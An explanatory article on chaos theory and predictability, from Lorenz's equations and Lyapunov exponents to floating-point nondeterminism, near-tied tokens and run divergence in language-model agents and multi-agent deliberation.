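# Chaos and the limits of predicting AI agents over long runs

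## What chaos is and how it limits prediction

In mathematics and physics, chaos is irregular motion that never repeats, in a system whose rules involve no randomness. Two copies of such a system that start in almost the same state stay close for a while, then drift apart until they are no more alike than two states drawn at random. A forecaster who knows the rules exactly but measures the starting state with a small error can therefore predict the details only for a limited time. Weather is the standard example. Henri Poincaré encountered chaos around 1890 in the motion of three bodies under gravity, and meteorologists began to quantify it in the 1960s.

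An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes something, acts and receives the result, sometimes over thousands of steps. Small differences between two runs might grow as they do in weather. If they did, nobody could predict in detail what the agent would do beyond some point, however well they understood it. Whether the differences grow that way depends on conditions that mathematicians have worked out for much simpler systems.

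### Lorenz's rerun and the equations of 1963

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that gives the next state from the current one. The state of a pendulum is its angle and speed, and that of a weather model is a long list of temperatures, pressures and winds. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run.

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, repeated part of a run of a simple weather model, taking his starting numbers from an earlier printout. The computer had stored 0.506127, but the printout showed only three digits, so Lorenz typed 0.506. After about two simulated months, the new results looked nothing like the old ones. The two printouts matched at first, then differed in the last digit. This difference, which came from the rounding, roughly doubled every four simulated days until the two runs no longer resembled each other.

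Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence: nearly identical starting states lead to widely different later states. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found it in a system far smaller than a weather model. He took the equations for a layer of fluid heated from below and cut them down to three variables. X is the strength of the circulation, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. Their rates of change are:

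X′ = −σX + σY

Y′ = −XZ + rX − Y

Z′ = XY − bZ

Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. The heating is constant and no term is random. Yet the solution spiralled outward around one state of steady convection, crossed to a second, returned after a single circuit, and kept switching between the two at irregular intervals.

Lorenz also gave a general argument that bounded motion that never repeats must be unstable, meaning that small differences grow. A trajectory that stays inside a bounded region must eventually come very close to a state it has already visited. If small differences did not grow, the system would then stay close to its earlier path and approximately repeat itself. Lorenz acknowledged one theoretical exception, a trajectory whose stability fades over time, but doubted that real fluids behave that way. He concluded that forecasting the atmosphere's sufficiently distant future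 is "impossible by any method" without exact knowledge of the present.

Lorenz did not know how far ahead the "sufficiently distant" future begins; his argument was consistent with a few days or a few centuries. Lorenz (1975) still stressed that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not give the rate. Most estimates of the rate, as Lorenz (1982) described, came from running a model twice from similar starting points and watching the runs separate, as Lorenz had done by accident in 1961. The word "chaos" does not appear in the 1963 paper, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*.

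### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two very close trajectories separate. If they start a distance δ apart, then after a time t they are about δe^(λt) apart. Formally, λ is the logarithm of the factor by which the distance has grown, divided by the elapsed time, in the limit of infinite time and infinitesimal starting distance. Nearby trajectories separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative.

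A system with several variables has several Lyapunov exponents. *Predictability*, a long review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, describes a small ball of starting states that the motion deforms into an ellipsoid, stretching it in some directions and squeezing it in others. The fastest stretching soon dominates the error, so "the Lyapunov exponent" usually means the largest one. For Lorenz's three equations, the review gives a value of 0.90 per unit of model time. One circuit around a steady state takes about 0.7 units, so a small error grows by a factor of roughly 1.9 per circuit. Lorenz had already found a similar factor by a different method. He noticed that the peak of Z on one circuit almost determines the peak on the next, and he idealised that relation as a rule that doubles the distance between neighbouring values each time, so that an error ε grows to 2^k ε after k circuits.

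Chaos is bounded, non-repeating deterministic motion with a positive Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent alone is not enough. If two savings accounts both earn 5 percent a year, and one opens with 1,000 euros and the other with 1,001, the gap between them grows exponentially. The balances are still predictable because they grow at the same rate as the gap, so an error of a tenth of a percent today is still a tenth of a percent in fifty years. In a chaotic system, the states stay within a limited region. The system's rule stretches the distances between nearby states and folds the result back into that region, so a small error soon becomes as large as the region itself.

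The prediction horizon now takes two lines. Let δ be the initial error and Δ the largest error the forecaster can accept. The forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the initial error, even large gains in measurement precision extend the forecast only a little. The doubling map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, shows this. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, written x → 2x mod 1. So 0.3 goes to 0.6, and 0.6 goes to 0.2. Each step doubles the distance between neighbouring numbers, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If the forecaster knows x to within 10^-6 and tolerates an error of 0.1, then T = ln(100,000)/ln 2 ≈ 16.6, and the error exceeds the tolerance at the seventeenth step. An instrument a thousand times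 more precise, with an error of 10^-9, extends the horizon by ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about ten steps. Another ten steps would require another thousandfold improvement.

Writing x in binary shows how the information is lost. Doubling a binary fraction moves every digit one place to the left, and the "mod 1" deletes the digit that crosses the point. A forecaster who knows x to within a millionth knows about twenty binary digits and loses one at each step. After seventeen steps about three are left, and after about twenty the state depends entirely on digits the forecaster never measured.

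Boffetta and colleagues call the formula "too naive to be of actual relevance" for realistic systems, partly because λ is an average growth rate. In Lorenz's equations with r = 28, the growth rate varies little along the trajectory, and measured horizons cluster around the formula's value. With r = 166.3, it varies strongly and some forecasts last far longer than the formula predicts, so a forecaster needs the whole distribution of horizons.

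The other reason, which matters more for systems with many parts, is that the exponent describes infinitesimal errors and picks up the fastest-growing error anywhere in the system. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of a light asteroid that moves chaotically among two heavy planets. The three bodies form one system with one positive exponent, so the formula assigns the planets the same short horizon as the asteroid. This is wrong, because the asteroid hardly moves the planets, and astronomers could forecast them for a very long time. In a toy model with a regular part and a chaotic part, the horizon of the regular part grew as 1/ε², where ε is the strength of the coupling between them. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows more generally that when a system has several characteristic time scales, the horizon for its large, slow features can be independent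 of the leading exponent.

### Lorenz's 1969 argument and the real butterfly effect

The forecasts discussed so far could always be extended with more effort, but in 1969 Lorenz proposed that some systems have a horizon that no amount of effort can extend. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains the argument with a weather model in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Such a model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models of 2024, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect, that treating the air as uniform is the only source of error, and that the model forecasts storms well for seven days.

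A bigger computer allows boxes half as wide. Errors then start at a smaller scale, where eddies change faster. If, for illustration, errors at that scale grow twice as fast, the finer boxes extend a seven-day forecast by only 3.5 days. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, so the total, 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), never exceeds 14 days. Lorenz's 1969 calculation gave a separate limit for each scale of motion: about an hour for features the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

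In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin used the title phrase to mean error growth that speeds up at smaller scales, so that the prediction horizon stays finite however small the initial error. They argue from the historical record that Lorenz had this effect in mind when he used the butterfly image, and that it is different from the ordinary, milder sensitive dependence of his 1963 equations.

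How much a smaller initial error extends a forecast depends on how the error's growth rate varies with its size. Let λ(x) be the exponential growth rate of an error of size x. The time an error needs to grow from δ to Δ is then the integral of 1/(xλ(x)) over x from δ to Δ. If λ is constant, this time is (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), which increases without limit as δ shrinks. For strong turbulence in three dimensions, theory and simulations in *Predictability in the large* both gave a growth rate proportional to x^-2. With λ(x) = A/x², the time is (Δ² − δ²)/(2A), which never exceeds Δ²/(2A), however small δ is.

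In a real fluid, error growth stops accelerating at very small scales. Viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, and below that size the growth rate levels off at the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. An observer who could measure at that scale would again gain a fixed amount of prediction time from each tenfold improvement in precision, but nobody can observe the whole atmosphere in such detail. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid motion have the finite prediction limit as a strict mathematical property.

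Meteorologists also dispute how far the argument applies to actual forecasts. It requires small eddies to turn over faster than large ones, which depends on how quickly the flow's energy falls off toward smaller scales. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* finds limited predictability when the energy falls off as the −5/3 power of the wavenumber (the number of waves per unit of length) and no such limit when it falls off as the −3 power. Durran and Gingrich (2014) looked at simulations of two winter storms and found that errors in the large-scale starting state dominated, which suggests that the smallest eddies are often not what makes a regional forecast fail. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, accept sensitive dependence but deny that an actual butterfly could cause a tornado, because friction between molecules would absorb such a small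 disturbance. The logic of the finite horizon survives these objections, but in any new kind of system someone has to measure how the growth rate changes with the size of the difference before invoking the stronger limit.

### Why chaos is not randomness, and what stays predictable

A chaotic system, such as the doubling map, follows exactly the same path whenever it starts from exactly the same state, while a random process can take different paths. Chaotic systems are unpredictable only because the forecaster does not know the present state exactly. A better measurement therefore always extends the forecast, if only a little, whereas no measurement helps predict a genuinely random draw.

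Chaos and randomness are hard to tell apart from their output alone. The binary digits of a typical starting number look just like a record of fair coin tosses, and Boffetta and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever distinguish the two. Ordinary computer random number generators make use of this resemblance. They are deterministic rules much like the doubling map, with a larger multiplier.

Lorenz pointed out in 1963 that a computer storing numbers with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states, so any bounded calculation must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat. Strictly speaking, no such calculation is chaotic. Lorenz set this point aside because the possible states can vastly outnumber the steps anyone will ever run.

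Even when we can no longer predict a chaotic system's trajectory, we can still predict some of its long-run behavior. An attractor is the set of states that a system's trajectories settle into, which can be a point, a cycle or a chaotic set. Trajectories of Lorenz's equations that start far from the attractor soon reach the same pair of thin surfaces, one around each steady state, and stay there. Lorenz calculated that the volume of a small cloud of starting states shrinks to 0.00007 of its original size during one circuit, even while the cloud stretches along the surfaces. Two trajectories on this attractor soon become unrelated from moment to moment, but over a long run they visit any given region with the same frequency.

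The doubling map is a simpler numerical example of this. From almost any starting point, x spends a tenth of its steps between 0 and 0.1 in the long run, and its average is one half. A forecaster who can't predict x at step 1,000 can still give the correct probability that it will be below 0.1. Mathematicians call a system ergodic when the long-run average along one typical trajectory equals the average over the whole attractor. According to an Imperial College London talk abstract, *Computation and the real world can a butterfly change the climate*, a butterfly that changes next month's storms is unlikely to change the climate if the weather is ergodic.

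A chaotic system's long-run statistics can withstand small changes in its starting state, but small changes in its rule are more likely to alter them. Boffetta and colleagues take the chaotic map x → 4x mod 1 and change it on one twelfth of its range. In the original map, the point 2/3 is fixed and nearby points move away from it. In the altered map, nearby points move towards it, and almost every trajectory eventually lands on it and stays, which ends the chaos and changes the long-run statistics. Boffetta and colleagues call this kind of alteration untypical, and in many systems the statistics survive small errors in the equations. A system can also have more than one attractor, in which case the starting state may determine which set of long-run frequencies applies.

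### Language models, agents and closed loops

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers have trained on text to predict how a passage continues. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A simple program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand rounds, and each round depends on all the earlier picks. In dynamical systems terms, the text so far is the state, and the network together with the method of picking is the rule.

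Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The program divides each token's score by the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results to add up to one, which gives the probability of each token. If the best token scores 2 and the runner-up scores 1, the best is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up at temperature 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, by convention, the program always takes the most likely next token, which engineers call greedy decoding. In theory, a greedy model is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Above zero, the output is random unless the operator fixes the sequence of random numbers used to pick tokens.

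An agent uses such a model, or another trained network, to act on something outside itself. A programming agent, for example, reads a bug report, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. For an agent built on a language model, the policy consists of the trained network, the standing instructions in its prompt, the temperature, and the software that turns its text into actions.

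The course of a run depends on both the agent's policy and its environment. Files, test results, customers who reply to the agent's emails and other programs on the network all affect what the agent observes next, and its actions affect them. The agent and its environment therefore form a closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input. The state of this loop includes the agent's text and memory and the condition of everything it acts on. The loop's trajectory is the sequence of these states over the whole run.

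The horizon formula requires a distance between two states, an initial error δ, a tolerance Δ, and a growth rate λ that stays reasonably steady while the error is small. These are easy to supply for a pendulum or a doubling map. But if two runs of an agent differ by one word in an email, it is not obvious how far apart they are, or whether the gap will grow steadily, jump, or close again. It is therefore unclear whether the formula applies to an agent's closed loop.

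## How a tiny difference changes what a language model writes

Two runs of a language model on the same prompt can differ slightly because the computer does not always add the same numbers in the same order, which can change the last digit of a sum. The next rounding may remove this difference. If it survives until two tokens have almost equal scores, it can reverse their ranking, and from then on the model continues a different text.

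### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, illustrates the resulting rounding with a format of three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format stores it as 1,250. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the first sum is rounded back to 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produced 102 different sums when added in 10,000 random orders.

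Language models usually run in coarser formats. BF16, a widely used 16-bit format, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, compared with 10 for FP16 and 23 for the 32-bit format FP32. The next number after 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same sum.

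The graphics processors that run language models split a long sum into parts, add the parts in parallel threads and then combine the partial sums. Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition changes because the timing of these threads varies. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical numbers each time, and no step in the usual calculation of a token depends on which thread finishes first.

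The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch's size determines how its programs split each sum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about the serving software SGLang, gives the same explanation. The same prompt sent twice may therefore produce slightly different sums because more people were using the server the second time, though the content of their requests doesn't affect the result.

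### Identical prompts at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting with no random draws. The 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company replaced the server's programs with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

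Different hardware has the same effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. One of the models, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. In BF16, its text differed between set-ups on more than 90 percent of the problems in the mathematics test MATH500, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

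The model's scores varied much less than its texts. Across the set-ups, its accuracy on MATH500 in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On AIME'24, a harder competition test with only 30 problems, the standard deviation was about 9 points, or fewer than three answers. The length of its answers to the same AIME problem varied far more, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

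### How a change grows or disappears inside the network

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers called the hidden state and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's numbers separately. A normalization step rescales the numbers before each block, and a residual connection adds the block's output to the numbers as they were before rescaling.

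In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer affect a small change in their input. They used each block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that relates small changes in input to changes in output. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest factor by which the block can stretch a small change, and it was above 1 for both kinds of block in every layer. In the feed-forward blocks, changes in random directions also grew on average, except in the first few layers.

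Attention takes a weighted average of earlier tokens, so a change in those tokens carries into the average. Averaging alone cannot amplify the change. But the change also shifts the weights, and this effect is nonlinear and can enlarge the difference.

Normalization has the opposite effect. It divides the hidden state by its overall size S, so it divides a small change by S too. If a block has made the state ten times larger, the next normalization makes any change to it ten times smaller. Normalization also removes the part of the change that points along the hidden state, but the residual connection bypasses this step, so the removed part still reaches later layers.

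Jaca and colleagues followed a change through whole layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. The proportionality broke down for very small changes, where FP16 rounding set a minimum size. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave qualitatively identical results.

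Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked at changes near the limit of rounding. They worked mainly in FP32, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. They shifted the numbers that represent the prompt by a distance ε and divided the resulting change in the final hidden state by ε. Three regimes appeared:

- Below a threshold that depends on the input, rounding erases the shift and the output stays the same to the last bit.
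- Somewhat larger shifts survive, and rounding errors dominate the response. The early layers amplify them by a factor that barely depends on the direction of the shift.
- For still larger shifts, the real change outweighs the rounding errors, and some directions matter more than others, as the Jacobian predicts.

To see how common the jumps were, Islam and colleagues moved the input along a line in tiny steps and divided the change in output at each step by the step's length. The median ratio was exactly zero, while the means ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps changed nothing, but an occasional step caused a jump, and dividing that jump by a tiny step gave a very large ratio. The jumps themselves were small, and the reported maximum drift of the hidden state over a sweep was between 0.0001 and 0.015.

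Averaging removed much of this apparent sensitivity. A single measurement in one direction gave a ratio above 900, but the average over 100 slightly varied runs was about 600, close to the theoretical value of 615. Changing the number format moved the boundaries between the regimes without removing them. Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability explains the failure rates of 23 to 31 percent that others have reported for multi-agent systems, but they experimented on single models and did not test this.

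### The near-tie between two tokens

At the end of the last layer, the network turns the hidden state into a score for every token. The token margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up's. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip, meaning a change of winner. Let z(a) be the score of the original winner, z(b) the score of another token, and Δz the change in each score between two runs. Token b overtakes a when

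Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b).

Suppose two tokens have scores of 12.00 and 11.97. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.03, the second token wins, because the relative change of 0.04 exceeds the margin of 0.03. If the second score had started at 6, the first token would still win after the same rounding.

Du and colleagues ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 school mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16. The two runs produced different texts on 59 problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 at the point where the texts first differed, so the median gap between the top two scores was zero. The median gap was 5.9 at comparable points in the runs that agreed. The error that had built up in the layers was about equally large in both groups, so it did not predict which runs would diverge.

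Recomputing the final scores in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001 raised the number of identical texts from 41 to 63. Recomputing could not fix 29 of the differing problems, where the margin was larger and the hidden states had already drifted apart. In another comparison, where only the batch differed, *MarginGate* (2026) found no measurable drift in the model's stored internal state before the first flip.

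Flips caused by batching also occur at narrow margins. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) counted 197 flips in about 30,000 steps of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The median margin was 0.125 at the flips and 6.25 over all steps. Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a flip, in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 percent to 43.91 percent in one run, and "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent in the other. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a score gap of about 0.125, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32.

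The boundary between two nearly tied tokens is also irregular. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", altered its numerical representation until the top two tokens were almost level, and then tested a fine grid of further changes no larger than 10^-8. Between 15.4 and 16.3 percent of neighbouring grid cells had different top tokens. On a grid of that size, the proportion would be below 1 percent if the boundary were a single smooth line, and about half if each cell's token were chosen by coin toss. Because the researchers constructed the tie, the result does not measure how often ordinary prompts come this close to one.

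The 197 flips amount to a chance p of about 0.66 percent per token, which gives a rough estimate of how long two runs stay identical. If every token had this same chance independently, two runs would still be identical after n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n, or about 52 percent after 100 tokens and 0.1 percent after 1,000. In real text, the chance varies from token to token. Du and colleagues found 10 to 15 points less exact agreement in reasoning models than in comparable ordinary ones, which they attribute to more uncertain intermediate steps.

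The chance p is roughly the share of steps whose margin is smaller than the rounding difference. If a rounding difference one tenth as large flips one tenth as many steps, the runs stay together about ten times as long, whereas a tenfold better measurement in the doubling map adds only about three steps to the prediction horizon. This estimate is at least consistent with the large drop in differing texts that Yuan and colleagues saw in FP32.

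### After the first different token

Once the texts differ, the two runs have different inputs, and a different word is a far larger change than a rounding error. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of each answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first mismatch, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

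Jaca and colleagues saw the same pattern when they slightly changed the numbers representing a prompt and let the model write at temperature zero. In about 90 percent of pairs, the texts stayed identical for a while and then split abruptly. While the texts matched, the runs differed only in their hidden states, and that difference sometimes shrank. An exponential curve therefore fitted the distances poorly, so the researchers instead used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until the two texts first differ. They describe the behaviour as a signature of chaos, but this does not settle whether it is chaos in the strict sense. All these results about whole texts come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

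The researchers also restricted how far back the model's attention could reach. With a window of one token, a change in the prompt could not spread, and the texts never split. With very small windows, they split almost at once. At intermediate sizes, the first few tokens were the same, then the altered prompt left the window and the texts stayed identical after that. With windows large enough to keep the prompt in view, the texts did split, but later than with very small windows. A difference therefore splits the texts only if it stays in the window until a near-tie occurs. The exact effect of window size depended on the size of the original change.

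Different texts often lead to the same result. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, 58 of the 100 mathematics problems ended in the same final answer, although only 41 had identical texts. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote short programs, the two versions both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6 percent of cases, but their text was identical in only 26.2 percent. On mathematics, however, 19 percent of that model's answers changed between right and wrong. Its overall accuracy moved only from 27 to 28 percent because the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out.

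An operator can remove the rounding differences by making the server add numbers in a fixed order. *CoRun* (2026) lists SGLang and vLLM, two widely used serving programs, among the systems that offer this. Fixing the order slows the server. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for deterministic output in a batch of 11 cut SGLang's total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Rechecking only the steps with narrow margins takes less computation. *MarginGate* restored identical texts by rechecking 18.56 percent of steps in an 8-billion-parameter model and 15.05 percent in a 14-billion-parameter one.

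### Pushing a committee of models at its near-ties

A run that repeats exactly can still be sensitive to small changes, as the doubling map is. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this with a committee of five agents that all used the same 7-billion-parameter model at temperature zero. The agents discussed three designs for universal health coverage over 20 rounds. Each agent added its message to a shared transcript that the next agent read, and the committee made a decision at the end.

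The researchers first checked that they could replay the discussion exactly. They then chose five messages and, from the first ten tokens of each, selected two with a low margin, one with a medium margin and one with a high margin. At the chosen token they shifted the hidden state once, in a late layer, and recorded whether the text changed within the next ten tokens, which they call a branch. They tested eight shift sizes, from zero to the full length of the hidden state.

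Low-margin positions branched in 604 of 5,120 trials, and high-margin positions in none of 2,560. Smaller checks varied one condition at a time:

| Test | Branches at low-margin positions | Branches at high-margin positions |
|---|---|---|
| Main committee | 604 of 5,120 (11.8%) | 0 of 2,560 |
| Only tokens that carry content | 136 of 1,260 (10.8%) | 0 of 1,260 |
| Five other policy questions | 542 of 3,640 (14.9%) | 3 of 1,820 (0.2%) |
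| A 3-billion-parameter model | 53 of 308 (17.2%) | 0 of 154 |
| Agents with neutral labels | 56 of 1,092 (5.1%) | 3 of 1,092 (0.3%) |

The largest shift, which was as big as the hidden state itself, produced 334 of the 604 branches. Without the two largest sizes, low-margin positions branched in 142 of 3,840 trials (3.7 percent) and high-margin positions in none of 1,920. The difference between low-margin and high-margin positions therefore does not depend on the largest shifts, but the low-margin rate falls from 11.8 percent to 3.7 percent without them.

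A second test checked whether the margin itself caused the branching. It shifted the hidden state slightly along the gradient of the margin, which is the direction that widens the gap between the top two tokens fastest, or in the opposite direction, which narrows it fastest. Shifts that narrowed the margin caused a branch in 43.3 percent of 360 trials, compared with 2.5 percent for shifts of the same size that widened it.

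Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the committee continue to the end from 15 of the low-margin branches. All 15 transcripts stayed different from the original. In four, a preference or decision later changed, and three ended with a different final decision. In 16 control runs without any shift, every later message matched the original. Branches produced by random shifts could also affect later messages. The margin determined whether a token changed, and the effect of that change depended on how the later agents used the altered text.

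The researchers selected these 15 cases because a branch had already occurred, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token alters a decision. All the tests cover one model, one policy question and one layer, and the trials cluster around five messages. The shifts were stress tests and do not imitate real hardware errors. The study also did not compare the committee with a single model or with agents that share no transcript, so it cannot show whether passing messages between agents increases the effect of a changed token.

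## How language-model agents differ from the systems of chaos theory

The definition of a Lyapunov exponent assumes a continuously varying state, a fixed deterministic rule, an arbitrarily small initial error, and unlimited time for the error to grow. A language-model agent does not fully meet any of these conditions. Its text changes in whole tokens, its choices are often random, its operator may replace the model halfway through a job, and its runs end. Small differences can still have large effects, but the horizon formula T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) often can't be used because the agent has no Lyapunov exponent λ.

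### The smallest difference between two texts

If two runs differ only in the model's hidden states, the difference disappears when the agent passes on only text, for example by saving notes to a file or sending a message to another program. A Lyapunov exponent is defined in the limit of infinitesimally small differences, which texts do not have because two texts are either identical or at least one token apart.

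Boffetta and colleagues note that Lyapunov exponents are undefined in any system with discrete states. A greedy model that reads a fixed number of tokens is such a system, and it must eventually repeat itself, like the computer calculations that Lorenz considered. If its rule were picked at random from all possible rules, its cycle would typically last about the square root of the number of states, for the same reason that a shared birthday becomes likely among only 23 people. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of just ten, there are 10^50 states and the cycle would last around 10^25 steps, more than any run will reach. But a trained model's rule is not random, and some loops built from language models nearly repeat within a few rounds.

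The missing limit also makes exponents hard to measure. When Jaca and colleagues fitted exponents to pairs of runs, the values were negative while the texts matched and positive after they diverged. They concluded that the discreteness of tokens prevents a reliable estimate of a single overall exponent.

### Growth rates for differences of finite size

In *Predictability in the large*, Aurell and colleagues defined a growth rate that does not need an infinitesimal error. A researcher measures the time T(δ, Δ) that a difference takes to grow from size δ to a somewhat larger size Δ, and repeats this for many pairs of runs. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent is

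λ(δ, Δ) = ⟨1/T(δ, Δ)⟩ ln(Δ/δ),

where the angle brackets stand for the average over pairs. When both sizes are very small, this is the ordinary exponent. At larger sizes it can take other values, as it does in turbulence.

Suppose that whenever two runs of a programming agent have produced code that differs in 1 percent of its lines, the difference takes 50 steps to grow to 2 percent. The finite-size exponent at that size is then ln 2/50, or about 0.014 per step. If growing from 10 to 20 percent takes 200 steps, the exponent at 10 percent is about 0.0035 per step. Calculating these exponents doesn't require a difference smaller than one line.

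The repair works less well for the text itself. According to *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, the ratio Δ/δ should not be too large, because a large ratio mixes growth at different scales. But the difference between two texts tends to skip the intermediate scales, as it did after the first mismatch in most of the answers Gond and colleagues compared. The result also depends on the distance measure. Jaca and colleagues found that the same kind of split looked abrupt under some measures and gradual under others, and smoother when they compared whole sentences instead of tokens.

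### Splitting by chance

A simple branching model describes text better than exponential growth does. In this model, two matching runs have the same small chance of splitting at each new token. If that chance is 0.001, half of all pairs have split after about 693 tokens (ln 0.5/ln 0.999).

In the branching model, pairs split at widely varying times. A tenth of them split within the first 105 tokens, and another tenth are still identical after 2,300. A pair has an even chance of matching for 693 tokens, and a pair that has already matched for that long has an even chance of matching for 693 more. But in the doubling map, every pair that starts a millionth apart takes 17 steps to drift a tenth apart. A forecaster can therefore calculate the step at which a forecast of the doubling map will fail, but can give only the probability that a pair in the branching model will have split by a given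 token.

The branching model can also look chaotic, although nothing in it grows exponentially. Suppose the distance between two runs is 0 before they split and 1 afterwards. The average distance over many pairs is then about 0.01 after 10 tokens, 0.02 after 20, 0.095 after 100 and 0.18 after 200. It grows roughly in proportion to time, then levels off. Fitting an exponential to these averages still gives a positive growth rate, which is 0.069 per token between tokens 10 and 20 and 0.0064 between tokens 100 and 200. A positive rate is therefore weak evidence of chaos unless it stays about the same over a range of distances and also appears in individual pairs.

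The model leaves out that the chance of a split varies from token to token and that different texts can lead back to the same answer or action.

### Random draws and the seed

Two identical copies of a chaotic system stay identical because the system is deterministic, but two runs of a language-model agent can diverge from the same starting state when the model samples at a temperature above zero. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, two independent runs pick different tokens 48 percent of the time.

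A program generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so an operator can repeat the same draws by fixing the seed. One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. Suppose the first token has probability 0.600 in one run and 0.599 in a slightly altered run. If both runs use the same random number, they choose differently only when it falls between 0.599 and 0.600, which happens once in a thousand draws on average. A shift of this size at every token would give exactly the branching model above. With separate random numbers, the runs would choose differently 48 percent of the time from sampling alone, which would hide the 0.1 percent caused by the alteration.

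Experimenters can use the seed to separate the possible causes of a difference:

| Starting text | Random draws | Likely source of a difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Rounding, or something in the environment |
| Slightly changed | Same | Sensitivity to the change |
| Same | Different | Sampling |

Physicists made the same distinction for systems with noise. Boffetta and colleagues describe a particle in a landscape with two valleys, pushed by random kicks. Two copies that receive the same kicks move closer together on average, so their Lyapunov exponent is negative, but copies that receive different kicks can end up in different valleys. Despite the negative exponent, the particle is therefore predictable only to someone who knows the kicks in advance. For this reason, *On the concept of complexity in random dynamical systems* proposed measuring how fast nearby trajectories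 separate under two different sets of random draws.

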